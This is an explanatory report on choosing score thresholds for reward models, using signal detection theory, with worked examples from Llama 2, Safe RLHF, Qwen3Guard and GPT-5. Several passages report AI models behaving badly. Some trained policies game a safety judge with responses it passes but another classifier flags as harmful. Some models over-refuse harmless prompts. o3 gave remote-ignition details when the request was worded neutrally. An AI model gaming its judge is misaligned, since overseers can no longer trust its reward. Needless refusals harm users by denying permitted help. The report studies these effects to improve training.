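# Choosing the threshold when reward models sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable

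## Signal detection theory and the points where training pipelines draw a cut

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and the score is meant to reflect their quality. Developers use these scores to steer training, and at several points they accept responses that score above some number and reject those below it. That number is called the cut, the threshold or, in psychology, the criterion. Because good and bad responses overlap in their scores, any cut accepts some bad responses and rejects some good ones. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s and became a standard tool for studying perception and memory, describes how moving the cut reduces one error while increasing the other, and where the cut should be.

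### How a reward model gets its scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic RLHF method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and rating them with the reward model.

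The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists pairwise comparison among the simplest and most common ways to gather the feedback behind that number: a person sees two responses and picks the better one. The usual statistical model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

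P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores gives a 50% probability that the first is preferred, and a gap of 2 in its favor gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until its gaps fit the recorded choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and therefore warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability the same, so the comparisons provide no basis for treating zero, or any other score, as the threshold for an acceptable response.

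Training pipelines need such a border all the same, in at least four places:

- **Filtering data.** Developers sample many responses, keep those that score above the cut, and train the policy to imitate what is left.
- **Paying 1 or 0.** In reinforcement learning, a response that passes earns a reward of 1 and a response that fails earns 0. The checker that decides, known as a verifier, may be a rule that compares final answers, a suite of software tests, or a model with a cut on its score.
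- **Switching between reward models.** Where one model scores safety and another helpfulness, a cut on the safety score can determine which of the two scores the policy trains on.
- **Labelling data for another reward model.** A graded estimate of quality becomes a label, right or wrong, and a new reward model learns from the labels. Any mistake in the cut then carries over into every score the new model gives.

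### Two distributions and one cut

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy starts with a person on a foggy street who hears something like footsteps and has to decide whether anyone is there. The evidence is stronger on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next even when the facts are the same. A reward score is the same kind of evidence about whether a response is acceptable.

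Suppose an invented reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 for unacceptable responses, mean 1.5 for acceptable ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the cut is at 0.75, halfway between the means, about 77% of acceptable responses score above it. This share is the true-positive rate, H, which psychologists call the hit rate. About 23% of unacceptable responses also score above the cut, and this share is the false-positive rate, F, which they call the false-alarm rate. The remaining acceptable responses are misses, and the remaining unacceptable ones are correct rejections.

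The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, here 1.5. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for H.) We can estimate d′ without seeing the distributions, as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In Landy's worked example, an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 without one, which gives a d′ of about 1.17. The same two rates also determine where the observer's cut lies.

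The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F as the cut moves from high to low. For the invented model, a cut of 1.5 accepts 50% of acceptable responses and 7% of unacceptable ones, while a cut of 0 accepts 93% of acceptable responses and 50% of unacceptable ones. Changing the cut moves along the same curve, whereas a better reward model has a curve that bulges further towards the corner where H is 1 and F is 0.

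The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal produces stronger evidence than a randomly chosen non-signal, as Landy proves. For the invented model, this is about 86%. Developers often judge a reward model by how frequently it ranks the better of two responses higher, a figure closely related to the area. This ranking accuracy measures sensitivity and does not indicate where to set the threshold. Two teams could use the same reward model and report the same ranking accuracy, even if one team's filter keeps nearly all responses and the other's rejects almost all of them.

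Overall accuracy also hides the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models decide whether a request warrants calling an external tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models distinguished the cases about equally well but erred in opposite directions, so the remedy for one would have made the other worse.

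Dong and colleagues then deliberately shifted the cut by adding a direction to a model's internal activations that made it more likely to act. In Mistral-24B, this raised the share of tool calls from 37% to 55%, while accuracy fell by only about three points. When they trained models to imitate steered versions of themselves, the cut shifted with no significant change in sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same analysis to refusals, with unsafe requests as the signal and an explicit refusal as the "yes". It found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told unsafe requests from safe ones.

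*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is, works like a change of payoffs, which should move only the cut. Temperature changed sensitivity too, because the answer being judged depends on it. The setting therefore alters the evidence as well as the decision. By contrast, moving a cut on stored reward scores leaves the scores unchanged. But once a policy trains on the accepted responses, the position of the last cut affects the next batch of responses, and therefore the score distributions for both acceptable and unacceptable responses.

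The assumption of equal spreads may also be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* estimated the ratio of the two standard deviations at 0.52 to 0.84 for the models it tested, where equal spreads would give 1. With unequal spreads the two curves cross twice, and Landy points out that the best rule then has two cuts instead of one. Suppose that in the invented model the unacceptable scores had a standard deviation of 1.5. With equal numbers of good and bad responses and equal payoffs, the best rule would accept scores between about 0.53 and 4.87 and reject anything higher, because a score that extreme would more likely belong to a bad response. Few responses score that high at the start of training, but optimization pushes a policy towards high scores, and an ordinary single cut would accept all the responses above 4.87.

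### Where the cut should lie

Choosing a point on the curve takes two further facts. One is the base rate, π, the share of responses that are acceptable before any sorting. The other is the payoffs, the values and costs attached to the four outcomes. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, use the standard expression for what a cut earns on average, which in present terms reads:

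average payoff = π × [H × value of a hit − (1 − H) × cost of a miss] + (1 − π) × [(1 − F) × value of a correct rejection − F × cost of a false positive]

In one example, a commuter looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to drive or cycle. If it rains on half of all days and the payoffs are balanced, the best cut is halfway between how rainy days and dry days look on average. The formula for expected payoff doesn't require normal distributions. Anyone with a few hundred labelled responses can compute the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F at each candidate cut, then choose the cut with the highest total payoff.

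With normal curves there is a closed formula, and it comes out in a few steps. Take one response with score x, and let p be the probability, given that score, that it is acceptable. Accepting it pays more on average than rejecting it when

p × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) ≥ (1 − p) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false positive)

Rearranged, the odds p/(1 − p) must be at least the ratio of the right-hand bracket to the left-hand one. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score x is among acceptable responses than among unacceptable ones. So the rule is to accept when the likelihood ratio reaches

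β* = [(1 − π)/π] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false positive) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

For two normal curves with means 0 and d′ and a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β* and solving for x gives the cut:

x* = d′/2 + ln β*/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the means. The second moves the cut up when good responses are rare or false positives are expensive, and down in the opposite cases. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the base rate and the payoffs shift the cut independently of each other. Applied to the invented reward model, the formula gives these results:

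| Situation | β* | Cut, x* | H | F | Acceptable share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half acceptable, equal payoffs | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| One in ten acceptable, equal payoffs | 9 | about 2.21 | 24% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Half acceptable, false positives weighted three to one | 3 | about 1.48 | 51% | 7% | 88% |

In the row with scarce good responses, 100 out of 1,000 responses are acceptable. A developer who leaves the cut at 0.75 accepts 77 of those and 204 bad ones, so most of the training set is bad. Moving the cut to 2.21 accepts 24 good responses and 12 bad ones, which reduces total errors from 227 to 88. But a filter that rejected everything would make only 100 errors. So at this base rate, if a miss is really as bad as a false positive, the best possible cut on this reward model is barely better than having no data at all.

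A better scorer would help. Raising d′ from 1.5 to 3 would hardly move the best cut (to about 2.23), but 78% of the good responses would pass, at nearly the same false-positive rate. With a d′ of 0.5, the formula puts the cut at about 4.6, where almost nothing passes. When the scorer is weak and the base rate or payoffs are lopsided, the decision should depend mostly on the base rate and payoffs rather than on the score.

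Setting the payoffs requires a judgement about the pipeline. In filtering, a false positive becomes an example for the policy to imitate, while a miss means sampling another response, which often takes little compute. This favours a high cut, but less strongly when the good responses that score low are of a particular kind, such as unusual but correct solutions, because extra samples will not replace what the filter removes. Where a cut routes responses between a safety score and a helpfulness score, a false positive may be a dangerous answer that then earns reward for being helpful, which could be far more than three times as bad as a miss.

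The formula describes where a cut should lie, but a decision maker may not put it there. Landy reports that people typically move their cut in the right direction but too little. In *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, by contrast, de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues (2025) trained rats and pigeons on a discrimination task, and the animals settled on the cuts that maximized their rewards. The classical theory also treats the cut as fixed within each condition. If it varies, estimates of both d′ and the cut from pooled data are biased, as de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues stress.

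### Raw scores and probabilities

Some scorers return a probability that the response is acceptable. Such a scorer is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the responses it rates at 0.7 turn out to be acceptable. For a calibrated scorer the rule is simpler than β*. Write c_FP for the whole stake on an unacceptable response (the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false positive) and c_FN for the whole stake on an acceptable one. The inequality above then reduces to accepting when

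p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the rule in this form. The base rate doesn't appear in it because p already accounts for it through Bayes' rule. However common good responses are, the cut is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad, and 0.75 when wrongly accepting a response is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. In the first two rows of the table, the cuts on the raw score differ (0.75 and 2.21), but each corresponds to a probability of 0.5 at its own base rate.

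The convenience depends on the base rate staying the same. Suppose a developer calibrates the invented scorer on data where half the responses are acceptable, then applies it to harder prompts where one in ten is. A response scoring 0.75 still gets a stated probability of 0.5, but its true probability is now 0.1. A response with a stated probability of 0.9 has a true probability of 0.5. The developer can correct this by multiplying the stated odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones, which here means multiplying by one ninth. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set out this correction for medical models, which are often trained on balanced data and then used on patients among whom the disease is rare.

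During policy training, the shift tends to run the other way, because training is meant to raise the share of good responses. If the developer calibrates when one in ten responses is acceptable and the policy improves to one in two, a cut at a stated probability of 0.5 still sits at a raw score of 2.21. That cut rejects 76% of the acceptable responses, including many whose true chance of being acceptable is close to 90%.

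For this correction, Flores and colleagues assume that only the proportions of acceptable and unacceptable cases change, and that each kind of case looks the same as before. Training can break this assumption, because a policy under optimization can start producing a new kind of bad response that scores well. Rescaling the odds can't fix that, so the developer needs new labels.

Flores and colleagues note that a decision at a single cut is correct as long as responses rated above the cut exceed that probability and responses rated below it fall short, even if the scores are otherwise miscalibrated. How much a calibration error matters therefore depends on the payoffs, which determine the cut. If the invented scorer were overconfident and doubled the log odds, true odds of 3 to 1 would appear as 9 to 1. With equal payoffs, the cut is 0.5, and the error would not affect decisions because even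 odds stay even. If false positives do enough extra harm to raise the cut to 0.75, the scorer would accept responses with true probabilities as low as 63%.

A well-calibrated scorer is not necessarily useful. One that scores every response at the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* similarly notes that expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not distinguish between models with different sensitivities and biases.

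### Whether payoffs belong in the scorer or at the cut

A developer can make a pipeline stricter about false positives in two ways. One is to train the scorer with a loss that penalizes them more heavily and keep the default cut of 0.5. The other is to train with a neutral loss and raise the cut. Gans argues for the neutral loss under certain conditions, and says the argument applies directly to scoring language model responses as acceptable or unacceptable.

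The neutral loss has to be a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a model minimizes its expected loss only by outputting the probability it actually assigns to a response being acceptable. Ordinary cross-entropy (log loss) is strictly proper, but weighted cross-entropy is not. With a weight of w₁ on acceptable examples and w₀ on unacceptable ones, a model that assigns probability q minimizes its expected loss by outputting w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)). If w₀ is three times w₁, a probability of 0.75 becomes an output of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted output then accepts the same responses as a threshold of 0.75 on the unweighted one, so up to this point it makes no difference whether the payoffs go in the loss weights or the threshold.

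The difference comes from imperfect learning. Real training adds regularization, stops early and runs on limited data, all of which make fine distinctions harder to learn. Gans models training as a trade-off between the gain from such distinctions and the difficulty of learning them, and shows that under the stated conditions weighting the loss reduces the gain, so the learned probabilities bunch closer to the average. Moving the cut afterwards does not recover distinctions the scorer never learned. As an illustration, suppose the neutral scorer rates half the responses at 0.8 and half at 0.2, while the weighted scorer, after its scores are converted back to calibrated probabilities, rates them at 0.7 and 0.3. With a cut at 0.75, the neutral scorer accepts half the responses and the weighted one accepts none. If a miss counts as 1 and a false positive as 3, the average loss is 0.4 for the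 neutral scorer and 0.5 for the weighted one.

The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and depends on two further conditions. First, the competing scorers must be rankable on a single scale of informativeness, which Gans calls a substantive restriction. Second, weighting must flatten the incentive to learn. Weighted cross-entropy does this, compared with the plain kind, only if neither weight exceeds 1. Weights of 1 and 1/3 meet this condition, but weights of 3 and 1, which express the same preference, do not. They enlarge the loss relative to the regularization, and weighting can then make the scorer more informative. The theorem therefore does not apply when a developer triples the penalty on false positives and changes nothing else.

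Gans also assumes that whoever uses the probabilities applies the right threshold without effort, which people often fail to do. Gans cites work by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) on radiologists who overrode well-calibrated AI scores with their own less accurate judgements, and shows that building the payoffs into the scorer can work better when probabilities are tiring to use. This objection matters much less inside a training pipeline, where code applies the threshold.

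The paper is theoretical and does not test its predicted loss of information on a reward model. Even without the theorem, a neutral scorer is useful because the developer can respond to a change in payoffs by changing the threshold, without retraining. But the scorer must estimate acceptability, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons estimates which of two responses people prefer. Turning its score into a probability of acceptability requires a set of responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

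### From pass or fail to a training update

In reinforcement learning, the verdict of 1 or 0 goes through one more calculation before it changes the policy. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of responses, often 8 or 16, and a verifier gives each a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that response. If two responses out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove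 that with 1-or-0 rewards the update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between the average passing and the average failing response. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group is evenly split, and a unanimous group produces no update. Two variants change this treatment of the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards unanimous groups.

A cut that suits a filter can therefore leave this kind of training with too little signal. In the example of the invented reward model, suppose that every prompt has the same base rate of one acceptable response in ten. At the payoff-optimal cut of 2.21, under 4% of responses pass, and about three quarters of all groups of eight contain no passing response and so provide no training signal. At a cut of 0.75, the responses all pass or all fail in only about 7% of groups, but nearly three out of four passing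 responses are bad, and GRPO gives each of them the same positive advantage as a good response in the same group.

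## Llama 2's safety cut-off at 0.15

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, and described in detail how it had trained the chat versions. The description includes a threshold on a reward score and the error rates at that threshold, so readers can roughly work out the trade-off between the two kinds of error.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta trained them separately because the two aims can conflict: detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful, but they are unsafe. Each model gives a response a score between 0 and 1. The policy needs a single reward per response, so Meta combined the scores with a rule:

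- On prompts that Meta had tagged as likely to draw unsafe responses, the reward is the safety score.
- On all other prompts, the reward is the safety score if that score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score if it is not.

The cut-off therefore matters only on untagged prompts, where a response must score at least 0.15 on safety before its helpfulness counts.

### What the gate rewards

Touvron and colleagues report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 at this cut-off, measured on Meta's safety test set. They count unsafe responses as positives, whereas this report has so far counted acceptable ones as positives. Their precision therefore means that 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 are unsafe, and their recall means that 55% of all unsafe responses score below 0.15. The other 45% of unsafe responses score 0.15 or higher and are accepted, so the false-positive rate F, as defined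 earlier, is 45%.

So on untagged prompts like those in the test set, nearly half of the unsafe responses pass the 0.15 cut-off and are rewarded for helpfulness. Once a response passes, a higher safety score does not increase its reward.

Some scores that Meta published show how much depends on the gate and the tag. Meta tuned versions of the model on different amounts of safety data and asked each for "spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast. Applying the reward rule to four of the answers gives:

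| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting joke, with a request not to hurt anyone | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Another insulting joke, with a similar request | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Refusal that offers milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Refusal with general advice about humor | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 |

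The first two answers are similar and have almost equal helpfulness scores. But the first falls just below the safety cut-off and the second just above it, so on an untagged prompt the second gets 13 times the reward of the first, and more than either refusal. If Meta had tagged the prompt, the plain refusal would get the highest reward.

The reward can also jump the wrong way at the cut-off, so that a response below it gets a higher reward than one above it. Meta's most safety-tuned version of Llama 2, asked what a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like, lectured the user instead of answering. The lecture scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. On an untagged prompt, its reward would be the helpfulness score of 0.07, which is less than the 0.14 that a response with a safety score of 0.14 would get.

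Before the reward reaches the policy, Meta converts the reward r to log odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), which undoes the squashing that kept the scores between 0 and 1. It then "whitens" the results, which normally means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Meta did this to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Neither step removes the jump. In log odds the two insulting jokes earn about −2.9 and +0.7, and whitening shrinks or stretches every gap by the same factor. The conversion to log odds also makes differences near 0 count for more. Raising a flagged response's safety score from 0.01 to 0.14 gains 2.8 units, while going from 0.40 to 0.53 gains only 0.5. So below the cut, the reward still pushes the policy strongly toward safer responses, which a flat reward of 0 would not do.

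### The same cut at other base rates

Precision depends on how common unsafe responses are, and Meta's test set had many of them. Meta does not report their share, but it does break down the pairs of responses in its safety data. In 18% of pairs one response was safe and the other unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, so 44% of the responses were unsafe. The test set probably had a similar mix, because averaging Meta's accuracy on the three kinds of pair, weighted by these shares, gives a figure within 0.2 points of the overall accuracy it reports.

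With 44% unsafe, a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.89 imply that the cut wrongly flags about 5.3% of safe responses. Keeping both rates fixed and changing only the mix gives, for every 10,000 responses:

| Share unsafe | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2,420 | 299 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 275 | 507 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 55 | 529 | 0.09 |

(If half the test set was unsafe, the cut wrongly flags 6.8% of safe responses, and precision at 5% unsafe is 0.30.)

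The lower rows are probably closer to the conditions in which the cut-off applied. Annotators wrote the safety prompts to provoke unsafe behavior, and Meta tagged prompts of that kind, so the cut-off had no effect on them. On ordinary untagged prompts, if 5% of responses are unsafe, about two in three flagged responses are safe, and training pushes the policy away from them. The cut-off still helps, because it lowers the unsafe share among responses rewarded for helpfulness from 5% to about 2.4%.

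All of this assumes that the cut catches 55% of unsafe responses wherever it is used, but recall can vary widely with the kind of unsafe case. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested a filter that blocks a prompt when its estimated probability of being harmful reaches a cut. The estimates came from Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Raising the cut from 0.5 to 0.765 reduced refusals of safe prompts from 10.8% to 4.0%. On the unsafe half of XSTest, whose prompts closely resemble safe ones, the share that got an answer rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. On AdvBench, a set of more obviously harmful requests, it rose from 2 prompts in 520 to about 4. Jev's estimates averaged 0.87 on the unsafe XSTest prompts and 0.98 on AdvBench, so few AdvBench prompts were near the cut. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would conclude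 that raising the cut lets through almost no additional harmful prompts.

### Which payoffs would justify 0.15

The two error rates can also be used to guess at the payoffs. Under the normal model with equal spreads, accepting 94.7% of safe responses and 45% of unsafe ones corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7 and a safe-to-unsafe likelihood ratio of about 0.28 at the cut. By the optimal-cut formula, that ratio should equal the odds that a response is unsafe, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept an unsafe response than to reject a safe one.

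If 44% of responses are unsafe, a cut-off of 0.15 is optimal only if flagging a safe response is nearly three times as bad as passing an unsafe one, which would be a strange preference for a safety filter. If 5% are unsafe, it is optimal if passing an unsafe response is about five times as bad as flagging a safe one, and at 1% about 27 times as bad. The cut-off is therefore either very lax or quite strict, depending on the base rate. Meta does not report the base rate on untagged prompts, so readers cannot infer from the cut-off how Meta weighed the two errors.

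If a score of 0.15 meant a 15% chance that a response is safe, the cut-off would imply that flagging a safe response is almost six times as bad as passing an unsafe one. Touvron and colleagues call their reward models well calibrated, but their evidence is that average scores rise with human ratings of quality, which is weaker than showing that about 15% of responses scored 0.15 are safe.

Meta does not say that it weighed trade-offs in choosing 0.15, and it reports no training runs with a different cut-off. In the closest experiment, it varied the amount of safety data. With more safety data, the average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack". A stricter cut-off could cause a similar rise in false refusals without noticeably changing the average helpfulness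 score.

### Retraining the scorer moves the cut

Meta also tested training the safety model with an extra loss term that teaches it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The term gives the scores a fixed reference point, which comparisons alone don't provide. Safe RLHF, another 2023 method, builds the same idea into a separate cost model.

With the cut at 0.5, the extra term raised recall of unsafe responses from 73.0% to 90.4%. Average accuracy at picking the preferred response in a pair rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Most of the gain in recall therefore seems to come from the scores of unsafe responses moving down past the cut rather than from better separation.

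Average accuracy is a weak test of separation, though, because 82% of the pairs contained two safe or two unsafe responses. Pairs with one of each are more informative, and accuracy on those rose from 93.0% to 94.3%. Under the normal model, it would have risen to about 97.5% if better separation had produced the whole gain in recall. The retrained model very likely also flagged more safe responses at a threshold of 0.5, but Meta does not report how many.

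The model with the extra term has the same average accuracy as Meta's final safety model, so they are probably the same model. If they are, raising its threshold from 0.15 to 0.5 would increase recall from 55% to 90% and, under the normal model, flag about a third of all safe responses. The midpoint of the scale may look neutral, but it would have been a very strict threshold. Meta also kept training new reward models as annotations arrived in weekly batches. Each new model can shift the scores, so a developer who keeps the threshold at 0.15 has to measure its error rates again for each one.

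### What later systems do

Some later designs keep Llama 2's tags but make the reward change less at the cut-off. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a safety reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones. The safety reward is 1 minus the response's harmfulness score, except that any response with harmfulness below 0.1 earns the full 1. Crossing that cut-off changes the reward by only 0.1, so a small scoring error near it has little effect.

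*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) shows that a pure pass-or-fail safety reward can make a model refuse too often. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, so its users can count controversial text as either safe or unsafe. The better choice depends on whose rules apply, and it differed between two public test sets. In the training experiment, a response earned 1 if the classifier labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Without visible reasoning, the share of responses that an independent classifier judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, but refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Many of those refusals were appropriate because most of the test prompts were harmful, but if the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least 64% of the 210 harmless ones.

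The Qwen team's alternative uses the helpfulness score as the reward, but caps it at −10 for unsafe responses and at −5 for refusals. The reward still changes abruptly at the threshold, but flagging a response as unsafe can never raise its reward, as it can in Llama 2. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and the independent classifier judged 98.1% of responses safe. But a second judge rated 86.5% of responses safe, compared with 99.7% under the pass-or-fail reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to limit both errors, which is to mix harmful and harmless tasks in training and give the judge the context it needs, such as the earlier conversation or the intent behind a jailbreak.

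OpenAI's earlier models, including o3, learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile this boundary was. When asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full details, but it refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which scores the response rather than judging the user's intent. The reward is h × s, where s is a safety score from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, and h is a helpfulness score that also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative.

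Meta's scores are defined differently, but putting them into this formula shows how the incentive changes. The two insulting jokes would get rewards of 0.03 and 0.12, the plain refusal 0.39, and the refusal with milder jokes 0.44. The highest reward now goes to the response that helps within limits, and a small change in a score never produces a large change in reward. Someone still has to weigh safety against helpfulness, but now does so when setting the scale for s. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one that is half as helpful, so they have to decide which violations deserve 0.5.

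Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer responses rated clearly unsafe. An automated grader rated it slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though OpenAI suggests these failures were mostly less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but those two models differ in many other ways. Even the controlled comparison changed both the example answers and the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the graded score.

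Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, come closer to isolating the effect of the cut. They trained models on harmful prompts with Jev as the safety judge. Some runs used a graded reward, equal to 1 minus Jev's probability of harm. Others used a cut, with a reward of 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They tracked how often the trained model produced responses that Jev confidently passed but a separate classifier labelled harmful. Such responses became more common in both runs with the cut and rarer in all 11 with the graded reward, although four of those 11 results were unclear enough to require a human audit under the paper's protocol. The comparison is uneven because only two runs used the cut, both with Llama-3.1-8B, but the judge was the same and only the form of its reward changed.

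## Giving a reward score a meaningful zero

The extra loss term in Llama 2's safety model gave its scores a reference point that comparisons alone do not provide. Without that reference point, a fixed threshold can be strict on one prompt and lax on another, even when the reward model ranks the responses to both prompts equally well.

### Why comparisons leave the zero open

For each recorded choice, a reward model that learns from comparisons minimizes the loss

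−log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other response)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Because both responses answer the same prompt, the constant that comparisons leave open can differ from prompt to prompt. The model could add 3 to every score on one prompt and subtract 5 on another, and no comparison in the data would count against it. A real network does settle on some offset for each prompt, but the comparisons never test whether that offset is right.

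Suppose the invented reward model, with its cut at 0.75, scores responses 0.75 too high on prompt A and 0.75 too low on prompt B. The last column gives Youden's index, J, which is H minus F and equals zero for a scorer no better than chance.

| Prompt | Mean, unacceptable | Mean, acceptable | H | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0 | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| A (+0.75) | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
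| B (−0.75) | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

On each prompt the model still ranks a good response above a bad one 86% of the time, but the single cut accepts half the bad responses to A and rejects half the good responses to B. If the two prompts are equally common, this cut has a J of 0.43, the highest any single cut can reach. A developer who pooled the two prompts and estimated d′ from the combined rates would get about 1.15 instead of 1.5, and might decide to train a better reward model when a separate cut for each prompt would be enough.

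The offsets do no harm if GRPO trains on the raw scores, because every response in a group shares the same offset and GRPO subtracts the group's mean. They matter when the developer converts scores to pass or fail before the mean is subtracted. With half the responses to each prompt acceptable, 72% pass on A and 28% on B.

### A boundary learned from labels

One remedy is to collect a second kind of annotation. For Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers first labelled each response on its own, as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The harmlessness data trained a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful responses. For a pair in which response 1 is the more harmful, the loss is

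−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues justify them with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of 0. Labelling a real response harmful then amounts to ranking it as more harmful than the imaginary one, which under the Bradley–Terry model has probability σ(C). Adding 3 to every cost on a prompt still cancels in the first term, but it now changes the other two.

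If the label terms alone determined the scores, C would be the log odds that a response is harmful, and zero would mean a 50% chance. If accepting a harmful response were three times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the right threshold would then be about C = −1.1. The meaning of zero also depends on how common harmful responses were in the annotated data, as any calibrated probability does.

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds. The first model put 95.6% of test responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly. In the second round, ranking accuracy rose to 76.1%, but accuracy at zero fell to 84.5%. The researchers had by then added prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers), which may have produced more borderline responses. A team that tracked only ranking accuracy would have missed the increase in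 classification errors from about 4% to 15%.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, one very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a second response is safe but slightly less so. Each comparison between the two raises the second response's cost, and each label lowers it. Five responses yield ten possible comparisons but only five labels. At two comparisons per label, the best-fitting cost for the second response is about +0.1, on the harmful side of zero.

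This result depends on counting each response's label once. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every pair includes the labels of both its responses, so the second response gets one label term for every comparison. Minimizing that loss in this example gives the second response a cost of −0.45, which is half that of the safer response and still on the harmless side. The comparisons do pull the cost towards zero, and a pipeline that counted each label only once could push it above zero, but the example does not show that Safe RLHF's own loss does this.

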